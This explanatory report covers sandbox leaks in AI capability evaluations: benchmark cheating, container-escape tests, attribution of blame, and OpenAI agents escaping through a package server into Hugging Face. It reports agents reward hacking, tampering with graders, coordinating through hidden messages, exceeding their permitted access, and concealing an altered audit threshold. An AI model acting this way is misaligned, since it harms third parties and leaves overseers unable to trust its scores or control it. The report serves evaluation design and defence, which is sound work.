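# Sandbox leaks in AI capability evaluations: finding them by red-teaming and telling them apart from model misalignment

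## What a sandbox leak is and how it can be misread

AI developers and government institutes test what a model can do by giving it tasks inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the model during the test. A sandbox leak is an unintended path by which information or access crosses the sandbox's boundary. Some leaks let answers in, so a high score no longer shows ability. Others let the model out, and it can then damage third parties' computers, as happened in the summer of 2026.

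After a leak, someone has to judge how far the event was due to the environment, the model or both, which is called attribution. The model may be misaligned, meaning disposed to act against what its developers or users intend, or it may have done roughly what anyone would expect in a badly built test. Attribution is hard because the model would often take the same actions in either case.

### How a capability evaluation runs

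A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. In the simplest form, a tester sends a question, the model answers, and a program marks the answer. Many evaluations now also give the model tools, such as a command line, and let it work over many steps. A model working this way is called an agent.

Evaluators begin the run with a task prompt that describes the problem and the rules. In a capture-the-flag task, a common security exercise, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a string of letters and numbers that the evaluators have hidden in a simulated environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, uses many such tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that agents have to hack to solve them, but only within a scope, the systems and actions that the exercise permits.

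A piece of software called the harness passes the prompt to the model. The model replies with a request, such as to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the request inside the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which then makes its next request. This can continue for thousands of turns. The model can run outside the sandbox. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, also stays outside and sends commands in, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how this separates running the model from the place where its commands take effect. So a report that a model "escaped" means that its commands took effect somewhere they should not have, not necessarily that a copy of it moved to another computer.

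When the agent stops, the harness scores the result, preferably by checking the state of the environment. In an example from *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), an agent has to send an email, and the grader checks the mock mail server's logs instead of asking the agent whether it sent the message. Because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time, evaluators repeat the task, each time from a clean copy of the environment. The harness also keeps a transcript, the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs in one run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together, which is easy to forget when something goes wrong.

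Evaluators often switch off some of a model's safeguards before testing it for dangerous skills. Developers usually ship their models with classifiers that block requests and actions that look like an attack. If evaluators left these on, they would mostly be measuring the classifiers, and they could mistake a blocked attempt for a lack of skill. In an alignment assessment of September 2026, Anthropic says it leaves classifiers out of cyber evaluations because they trigger so often. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the purpose of switching off safeguards is to find a model's maximum capability under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

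That is a sensible way to measure, but it depends heavily on the sandbox. Gold explained for CNN in *What went wrong* that companies remove the guardrails on the assumption that the test environment will contain the model. If the sandbox leaks, the only remaining safeguard is whatever restraint the model learned in training.

### Leaks inward and outward

AISI sorts isolation along three axes: tooling (what the agent can use), host (whether it can break into the machine that runs the sandbox) and network (which outside systems it can contact). Few useful sandboxes are completely closed on all three. For example, an agent may need to download software for its task, in which case evaluators put the necessary network services on an allowlist, a list of services the agent is allowed to contact. Each of these services may give the agent access to more than the evaluators intended.

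An inward leak gives the agent answers, scoring rules or other information that should be hidden from it. For example, evaluators might ask an agent to fix a bug in an old version of a program but leave the program's later history, including the fix, in the folder they give it. The agent can then copy the fix. This harms nobody outside the test, but it makes the score worthless as a measure of programming skill. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from grader gaming, in which the agent exploits a weakness in the scoring, for instance by disabling checks that its program would otherwise fail. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, but grader gaming can happen without a leak.

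An outward leak lets the agent reach systems outside the test. For example, evaluators might build a simulated office network but forget a firewall rule, so that an agent looking for neighbouring machines also finds the file servers of a real office. The score may still be valid if the agent then finds the flag by the intended route, but the leak harms whoever owns the file servers. One run can contain leaks in both directions, because an agent that gets onto the internet through a gap may find a published solution and bring it back into the test.

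Access that evaluators grant on purpose is not a leak in this sense, even if it turns out badly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the events of summer 2026 included both accidental and deliberate internet access. Fixing a leak means finding the gap and closing it, but evaluators already know about access they granted, so they have to reconsider the decision to grant it.

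An outward leak often comes with a false statement in the prompt. The evaluators write, and believe, that the agent has no internet access, but a configuration error has left the connection open. If the agent finds a login page on the real internet, the prompt implies that the page is part of the simulation and that breaking in is part of the task. An agent that relies on the prompt will do harm by following its instructions, but an agent with good evidence that the prompt is wrong can do the same harm and cite the prompt as its reason. An investigator cannot tell the two apart from their actions alone.

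Prompts can mislead in other ways. AISI describes a misconfigured prompt that wrongly implied the task had no solution within its scope, and it sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. Evaluators may also forget to state the scope, so the agent has to guess which machines it may attack.

### Attacking the test instead of the model

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. In AI, the word usually refers to attacks on the model, in which testers write prompts and stage situations to see whether it will do something harmful. In environment red-teaming, testers instead attack the sandbox, the harness and the scoring program, and they can do so before running the model they intend to evaluate.

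Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated version called BenchJack, which guides a coding agent through an audit of a benchmark (a published set of test tasks with its scoring software). The coding agent first maps how the evaluation works and where the scoring program handles anything a tested agent could have altered. It then searches for eight known types of flaw, including answers within the agent's reach and needless permissions such as unrestricted internet access. Finally, it writes an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks, using only what a model could see and do in an ordinary run. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks.

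An exploit of this kind proves that a path exists, but only testing a particular model can show how often that model would take it. A model's good behaviour also proves little about the environment, because a gap that one model never used is still there for the next. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on transcript searches, which can reveal a flaw only after some agent has used it.

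However, Wang and colleagues' own method, BenchJack, searches for ways to raise the score. It is therefore best at finding inward leaks and weak graders, and can miss flaws that don't affect the score. They acknowledge that extra internet access may give no immediate exploit if nothing useful is online. But in a security test with the safeguards off, that access could be the most dangerous flaw in the set-up, and an audit that ranked flaws by their effect on the score would put it near the bottom.

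### Two errors of attribution

One way to misread a leak is to blame the model for behaviour that the environment encouraged. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique by researchers at AISI, identifies this error in studies of "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares those studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which trainers unconsciously prompted the animals to make the signs they hoped to see. It argues that researchers on scheming often build scenarios that steer a model towards a bad act, then report the act without an adequate control condition to show what the model does otherwise. In one widely cited study, the experimenters instructed models to underperform on a test, and the models did. The paper points out that this result does not rule out the more mundane hypothesis that models tend to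 follow instructions.

Evaluators may order an agent to break into the machines it finds and assure it that all of them are fictional. If the sandbox leaks, the agent may well break into a real one. Before calling that misalignment, evaluators would want to know what the model does when the prompt is accurate.

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes a fair reply from Lynch, who defended an experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. The experimenters had closed off the other options one by one, but the model could still have recognised blackmail as harmful and accepted being replaced. An agent can likewise leave a badly designed task unfinished if there is no harmless way to finish it. The reply is weaker when the prompt contains false information, because it assumes the model could see the harm.

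A developer who wrongly blames the model may hold back or retrain a sound one. The environment goes unfixed because the problem seems to be explained, and the next model meets the same gap. If the leak was inward, the scores also remain wrong and unfair. *Background*, from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, observes that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions. Companies use such scores to choose models and to decide on investment and deployment.

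Evaluators can make the same mistake when a model simply fails a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected more decimal places. The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was run in a less restrictive harness. An error of that size in a test of dangerous skills could lead evaluators to judge a dangerous model harmless.

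When judging whether a score is valid, NIST disregards the model's intent and considers only whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. AISI's definition of cheating depends instead on whether the agent left the scope or broke a rule, but AISI's use of the label doesn't necessarily imply deceptive intent either. A reader who takes "the model cheated" in such a report as a judgment of the model's motives infers more than the evaluators claimed.

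The opposite error is to excuse the model because the environment was faulty. Investigators may do this because the fault is real and often quick to fix, and because the transcript may seem to support the excuse. For example, an agent may say in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) that its environment is simulated, and the investigator may take this as an accurate report of what it believed. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic withdrew claims it had based on such statements. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often they had not reasoned about the cheating in their chain of thought either. AISI allows that some of this may be genuine misunderstanding, so the model's own statements cannot settle whether the faulty environment excuses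 its behavior.

AISI now says that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. Anthropic says that a model should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail. These are separate requirements, so proving that the evaluators failed to contain a model does not show that it behaved appropriately.

If a developer excuses misalignment as a sandbox leak, the model goes unfixed. The developer closes the gap, repeats the test and gets a clean transcript, but doesn't learn what the model would do at the next gap, which might be in a customer's network where nobody reads the transcripts. The developer then decides whether to release the model based on a repair to the sandbox.

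A hypothetical case shows how a sandbox leak and model misalignment can occur in the same event. Evaluators ask an agent to find a flag in the records of a fictional clinic and tell it that the network is closed, but a forgotten route leads to the mail server of the company that built the exercise. The agent finds the server, notes in its chain of thought that the messages carry today's date and the names of real employees, and concludes that this is probably not a simulation. It then resets an administrator's password to search every mailbox for the flag.

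The forgotten route and the false assurance are faults in the test, and would be even if the agent had turned back. The password reset is evidence about the model, because the agent had correctly concluded that the messages were real and carried on anyway. Closing the route would not change that behavior. If the agent had believed the messages were realistic fakes, the evidence against it would be much weaker, and the investigators would have to rerun the episode with clearer signs of reality before they could say much about the model.

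## Leaked answers and weak containers, September 2024 to June 2026

### A broken task in OpenAI's o1 tests

In September 2024, OpenAI reported a case of a resourceful model in a faulty test. The *o1 system card*, the safety report for o1-preview and o1-mini, describes tests on more than a hundred capture-the-flag tasks. In one task, the model had to break into software running in a container, an isolated environment in which a program runs as if it had the computer to itself. A bug in OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure kept the container from starting, so the task could not be solved as intended.

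When o1-preview couldn't connect to its target, it treated the failure as a network fault and scanned the network. It didn't find the target, but it found the control interface for Docker, the program that managed the containers. A misconfiguration had left this interface accessible. The model used it to locate the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. It then started a new copy of the container with a command that printed the flag.

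OpenAI reported the episode as reward hacking. It called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model, but said in the same sentence that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and access. Both descriptions can be right, because a pattern of behaviour that is benign in one case could do harm in another. The card describes a single attempt and no comparison with a working container, so it can't show how readily the model would have bypassed a task it was able to solve.

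The press described the incident in more alarming terms. ZME Science, a popular science site, wrote that the model had "hacked its own challenge" and broken out of its virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It called the incident "more unsettling than exciting" and thought it safe to assume that advanced models may at some point try to escape confinement. The card says that the model accessed a service on the virtual machine, not that it got out. OpenAI also said that its infrastructure had stayed secure, because it relied on neither Docker nor the virtual machine for security. Still, the alarmed reading is not surprising, since OpenAI itself had used the phrase "power seeking" for behavior it also called troubleshooting.

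In the December 2024 card for the full o1 model, OpenAI said it had not observed this reward hacking again on its cybersecurity tasks. Either a better-behaved model or a repaired test would explain that.

According to a footnote in the September card, most of the solutions the two models found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen, such as a simple programming trick where the organisers expected an advanced one. Finding an easier way in is a large part of hacking, so evaluators can't treat every unexpected solution as a leak and have to decide what the task was supposed to measure.

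### Agents that looked up the answer

In programming benchmarks, the leak is usually more mundane. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix about 500 real bugs from open-source projects. People have already fixed all of these bugs, and each project uses a program called git to keep a history of its versions. According to NIST, users of the benchmark discovered in 2025 that agents were searching this history for information about later versions of the code. The benchmark's maintainers had published logs of earlier runs, so outsiders could check how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

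Removing the history closes only one route to the answer. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, a company that develops coding models, reports that once the local copy was clean, the next exploit was to find the project and its reference solution on GitHub, where much open-source code is published.

To see how often such things had happened in its own tests, CAISI searched its old transcripts with AI reviewers and had people confirm each successful case. Hamin and Edelman give the shares of logs in which an agent succeeded by cheating:

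| Benchmark | How the agent succeeded | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server by brute force instead of exploiting the specified flaw | 4.8% |

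The first two rows are inward leaks and the others are grader gaming. On Cybench, CAISI found three such runs by OpenAI's GPT-5, one by OpenAI's older model o3, and none by the other models. CAISI also discovered that it had caused a leak itself by accidentally leaving a flag in a configuration file that agents could read.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were far more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. AISI later counted attempts to cheat in its own cyber tests, and according to The Decoder, it found them in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Those rates are much higher than CAISI's, mostly because CAISI's table counts only cheating that worked.

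The entries in CAISI's table don't necessarily show that a model disobeyed instructions. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI's prompts had not told models they couldn't look up Cybench flags on the internet, so GPT-5's searches broke no stated rule, even though they invalidated the measurement. The CVE-Bench prompt was too restrictive, because it forbade looking up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, while CAISI thought it reasonable for agents to download the source code. CAISI rewrote the rules and decided to run coding evaluations offline and to limit internet access in cyber evaluations to package installation and an allowlist of websites.

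In 2026, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reported a much larger effect, found in an audit by Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its "max" setting, on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the problem and the transcript but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the git history in 9%.

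Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a stricter harness that removed the history before each run and blocked network access except to approved package registries, where programmers download software components. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Some models used the leak much more than others, so closing it changed their ranking. Jain ranks 18 combinations of model and effort setting on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 falls from ninth in the ordinary harness to last in the strict one, while Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting rises from fifteenth to eighth. The ordinary ranking therefore partly reflected how good the models were at finding answers.

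Cursor has a commercial interest here, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from non-public code, such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result that doesn't favor the company. The technical caveats are more serious. Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a repair in which the SWE-bench team removed future history, so part of the leak had already been fixed. Cutting off the internet also blocks legitimate help, such as documentation, which may explain some of the drop. Jain adds that attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

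Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models hack far more, but notes that OpenAI's models did not show the same escalation. AISI found no clear relation between capability and the rate of attempted cheating in its cyber tests, and thinks training methods matter a good deal. It is safer to conclude that an old benchmark environment can look sound for years and then fail when it is used to test a model that searches for leaks.

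Answers can also reach a model before the test begins, through its training data. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) gave models so little context that finding the right files to edit should have been logically impossible. They were still six times better at finding them on SWE-bench Verified than on the comparison benchmarks, which suggests that they had seen many of the tasks in training. Sealing the sandbox does not prevent this kind of leak. A benchmark newer than the model's training data can still leak its answers during the run.

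### Auditing the benchmarks

Several groups, including Wang and colleagues with BenchJack, have examined the tests and graders themselves instead of searching transcripts. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the hand-written tests in SWE-bench had passed incorrect patches. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after an internal audit which, according to R&D World, found flawed tests in 59.4% of an audited subset of problems. A flawed test needn't involve a leak or reward hacking, since an agent trying to solve the problem as intended can pass with an incorrect patch or fail with a correct one.

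The most direct way to provoke cheating is to remove the honest solution. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, and NIST reports that some leading models cheated on them in a majority of cases. Since no legitimate solution exists, every pass must come from a shortcut, so evaluators can identify cheating without debating the transcript. But these rates don't measure how often the same model would cheat on a task it could solve, and the o1 case suggests that the difference could be large.

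The research nonprofit METR found in 2025 that the rate of reward hacking reached 100% of runs on some tasks where the model could see the scoring function, according to R&D World. These tasks are a case of inward leak by design, because the scoring rules came with the problem.

### Three ways to score a run that used a leak

Once evaluators have found the affected runs, they still have to decide how to score them. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it solved 8 of those 50 through a leak. If those 8 count as successes, the score is 50%. If they count as failures, it is 42%. If the evaluators drop the 8 tasks, the agent has solved 42 of 92, or 45.7%.

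Each figure depends on an assumption about what the agent would have done with the leak closed. Counting the 8 as successes assumes that it would have solved all of them, and counting them as failures assumes that it would have solved none. Dropping them assumes that it would have solved them at the same rate as the other 92, or about 3.7 of the 8 (8 × 42/92). That estimate is too high if the agent uses leaks mainly when a task is too hard for it.

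Dropping runs can even raise the score. If the agent had also looked for leaked answers in 12 other tasks but failed them, dropping all 20 affected tasks would leave 42 solved out of 80, or 52.5%. An evaluator who drops runs therefore has to say whether that includes these failed runs.

CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs where rule-breaking is rare and automatically marking them as failures where it is common. The second policy removes the reward for cheating, but it can badly understate what a model can do. Cursor's figures allow a rough check. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used retrieved fixes, marking them all as failures would cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. In the strict harness it scored 73.0%, so it seems the model could have solved most of the tasks whose answers it looked up. Evaluators who have the resources to close the leak and rerun the test can measure the model's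 score without the leak instead of estimating it.

In June 2026, METR couldn't settle on a capability figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. METR reports a model's capability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model over a hundred coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had with any public model tested in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

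| Treatment of the affected runs | The example above | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 50% | Over 270 hours | None given |
| Count as failures | 42% | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 45.7% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The first estimate is at least 24 times the second. In the simple example, the choice moved the score by only 8 points because every task had the same weight. A time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative ones. According to Transformer, a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

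METR considers none of the three numbers robust, so it instead based its judgment that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, although it says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the rate of cheating, so it doesn't attribute all of it to the model. It did count cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the model's "overt undesirable propensities", and was somewhat reassured that they were overt. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer of them, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. On that view, a clean transcript from a later model would not by itself show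 that developers had fixed the problem.

### What SandboxEscapeBench tested

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI and the University of Oxford, introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can get out of the kind of container that evaluators and developers commonly use. Escape is the task in this benchmark, whereas the benchmarks above were meant to measure something else and leaks interfered.

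The agent starts with a command line inside a container and has to read a flag stored on the host, the machine running the container. The prompt tells the agent that it is in a container and that the aim is to escape, but doesn't name the weakness. For safety, the researchers used a virtual machine as the host, so an agent that escapes the container is still in a closed environment. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* calls this a "sandbox-within-a-sandbox".

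There are 18 scenarios in three layers. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines, and eight concern the runtime, which starts and runs each container. Six concern the kernel, the core of the operating system, which a container shares with its host. Some of the faults are careless settings, such as excessive privileges or an exposed control interface, and others are known but unpatched software flaws. The researchers rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced security professional would need, from under ten minutes to one or two hours.

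In the first round, each model had five attempts at each scenario and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The leading models often succeeded at the two easiest levels, which include an exposed Docker interface much like the one o1-preview found in 2024. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved any scenario at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse overall, and success rates rose with the token budget. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

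About two months later, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview exceeded those upper limits, solving every scenario at least once in five attempts. The budget was 40 times larger than before, so the improvement isn't due to the model alone. In all 14 of the model's failed runs, the sandbox had become unresponsive, typically because the agent had crashed it while trying to break out. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure, on the grounds that in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent.

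Low scores may also understate a model's ability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. The paper suggests that training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and about 46% of all its runs contained language resembling a refusal. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from unwillingness, which another prompt or a version without safeguards might remove.

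The most instructive result for environment red-teaming is that, during the test's development, models found four escape routes its designers hadn't intended. Two relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine, and the other two on known kernel flaws other than the one under test. The designers were security specialists building a test of sandbox escape, yet they learned about these gaps only from transcripts. They closed the gaps and recommend that developers treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient isolation by default.

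SandboxEscapeBench covers only known flaws that the researchers deliberately introduced, with no monitoring to evade. It excludes escapes from the virtual machine itself and attempts to persuade the staff. Because the prompt orders the agent to escape, a successful escape doesn't show whether a model would try to escape unasked.

For capability evaluations, the benchmark's most important omission is probably the network. The agent already had internet access, so it had no network restriction to defeat. Where evaluators do restrict the network, each service on the allowlist is an application that may have flaws. Marchand and colleagues excluded application flaws because they depend on which applications a particular system runs. That is reasonable for a standard benchmark, but a container could withstand all 18 scenarios while an allowed service offered a way out. Passing the benchmark therefore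 could not have shown that any particular evaluator's network was secure. That includes the network in which OpenAI's agents were working in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests that OpenAI ran without its deployed cyber safeguards.

### How the Misalignment Bounty judged prompted behaviour

SandboxEscapeBench tests what an agent can do when told to misbehave. In August and September 2025, Palisade Research ran a competition, the Misalignment Bounty, that asked the public for cases in which an agent misbehaved without being told to. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report in *Misalignment Bounty* that the competition received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine.

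Contestants sent in a prompt and a container with everything the agent would need. The organisers ran an agent based on o3 in the container, used another model to search the logs for genuine misalignment, and then reviewed the examples themselves. One of their eight criteria was "spontaneous occurrence", meaning that the misbehaviour should arise without contrived prompts or deliberate abuse. When they published the winning prompts, they marked in red any wording that might have nudged the agent.

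This lets readers see the possible pressure but doesn't measure its effect. The organisers did not test variations of the prompts, and they acknowledge that contestants could keep refining a submission until it met the criteria. The criteria also included "viral potential". Nine awards out of 295 therefore can't be taken as a rate of misalignment, and the winning cases are best treated as leads for others to test.

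One winner, a financial audit, shows why the variations matter. The agent had to run an audit script and then pass a checker, and the prompt said a successful validation was needed to close the quarter. Because of a bug, the script always reported zero anomalies, but the checker required five to seven. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000 and manually edited the total in the report. Later it repaired the script but left the lower threshold in place. When asked how it had completed the task, it declined to explain.

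Even without the script's bug, the validation could not have succeeded under the original definition. Only two of the five transactions in the agent's final report met that definition, one for 11,000 and one at a casino, so an agent that repaired the script and changed nothing else would have reported two anomalies and failed the check. The only honest option was to say that the validation could not succeed. The environment created the pressure to alter the definition, but it did not require the agent to keep quiet about the change. A rerun with a working script and a checker that accepted two anomalies would show whether the agent still changed the threshold when it had no need to.

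## The OpenAI breakout into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation that, like the financial audit, seems to have included tasks with no honest solution. Agents working on it got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI gave a first account on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent investigation the same day as the technical report. The accounts largely agree on what happened but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve, which affects how much of the event to attribute to the models.

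### An evaluation with one permitted service

OpenAI calls the benchmark ExploitGym. An Anthropic footnote calls it CyberGym, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) treats CyberGym as a separate, very similar benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. In an ExploitGym task, the agent has to turn a specified software vulnerability into a working attack that retrieves a flag. The instructions made clear that the agent should use only that vulnerability and would fail if it took another route.

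Some vulnerabilities can't be exploited this way, and it isn't always easy to tell which ones in advance. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), though some of those may be possible but very hard.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) says in its July disclosure that it ran the evaluation without its production classifiers and with reduced cyber refusals. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to comply with any request. So both presumably still had some learned restraint.

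Each agent worked in its own container without a direct internet connection. Agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them contact Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. Artifactory was connected to the internet. It fetched packages from public registries and kept copies for later requests.

### Two months of warning signs

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring, at first in training runs. OpenAI sets out the main events in its August report:

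| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed | No response reported |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes on it | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through it | A team noticed disallowed internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of it during an ExploitGym run | Staff traced an alert to the run and let it continue |
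| 4–6 July | Used it so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Started new ExploitGym runs | Had approved the restart of cyber evaluations |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signs. The June decision is the hardest to defend, because responders already knew that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages even after the July outage.

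The repair soon failed. The first transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 00:06 agents had again reached a public website.

### The intrusion and its discovery

On 9 July, agents broke into a CyberGym application that a third party was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a more convenient base on the internet. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's servers, first to read internal information and then to run their own commands. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrative access across several clusters of machines.

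Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. The company recognised the intruder as an autonomous agent system but, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, did not know which model it used.

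On 19 July, OpenAI received a separate alert about unusual activity in its own infrastructure. That day, agents running on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator control. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so, and that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

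In its first disclosure, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already detected, stopped and announced the intrusion by then.

### How an allowlist extends an agent's reach

An allowlist with a single entry is strict as long as the agent can only use that service as intended. But an agent that takes control of the service can reach everything the service can reach, and if it takes control of something there, its reach grows again. In July the chain ran from the sandbox to Artifactory, then to the internet, and from there to the rented application and Hugging Face. OpenAI calls such routes "transitive" paths. Reading the allowlist won't reveal them, because they depend on what the listed services can connect to.

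OpenAI's July statement that the agents had no direct internet access was therefore accurate, but it described only the first connection. That is a weak guarantee in a cybersecurity capability evaluation, because evaluators ask the agents to take control of software, and the agents could do the same to Artifactory.

All the agents shared the server, which caused another leak. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they could see traces of each other's package requests and leave messages in folder names. Wijk and colleagues explain that this required only the minimum permissions needed to install packages, and that, as they understand it, JFrog did not explicitly design Artifactory to keep users from communicating. So even if Artifactory had had no vulnerabilities, one agent could have used the main message board to pass a discovery to hundreds of others.

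### Whether red-teaming could have found it

The agents reached the internet through a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker did not yet know about, so a scan for known flaws would have missed it. Environment red-teaming might have found it, particularly if the testers had used the models that OpenAI was about to evaluate, because those models found it. But finding one flaw would not have been enough, because agents exploited several vulnerabilities in Artifactory between May and July, and OpenAI had just blocked the ones it knew about when they found another.

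A red team could have found the design fault without discovering any vulnerability. It could have assumed that an agent would eventually take over Artifactory, and had a tester with administrator control of a copy check what was reachable from there. The tester would have found that this included the public internet.

OpenAI hardly needed to make that assumption, because agents had reached the internet through Artifactory in May and taken control of Artifactory in June. If OpenAI had treated those events as red-team findings, someone would have been responsible for the problem "agents can get out through the package server" and would have retested the server before closing it. OpenAI instead blocked particular flaws, and its report mentions no attempt to attack the rebuilt server before the evaluations resumed. The next ExploitGym run was in effect the retest, and a failure would let agents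 reach the real internet.

Several precautions would have limited the damage even if nobody had found the flaw. The most effective would probably have been to load Artifactory with the necessary packages in advance and cut its outside connection. An agent that took it over would then have reached only those packages and perhaps some neighbouring machines. The drawback is that evaluators have to predict which packages the agents will need, and some runs will fail because they guessed wrong. A less drastic option is a separate firewall that lets the server contact only the package registries, although this is safe only if the registries offer no way further out.

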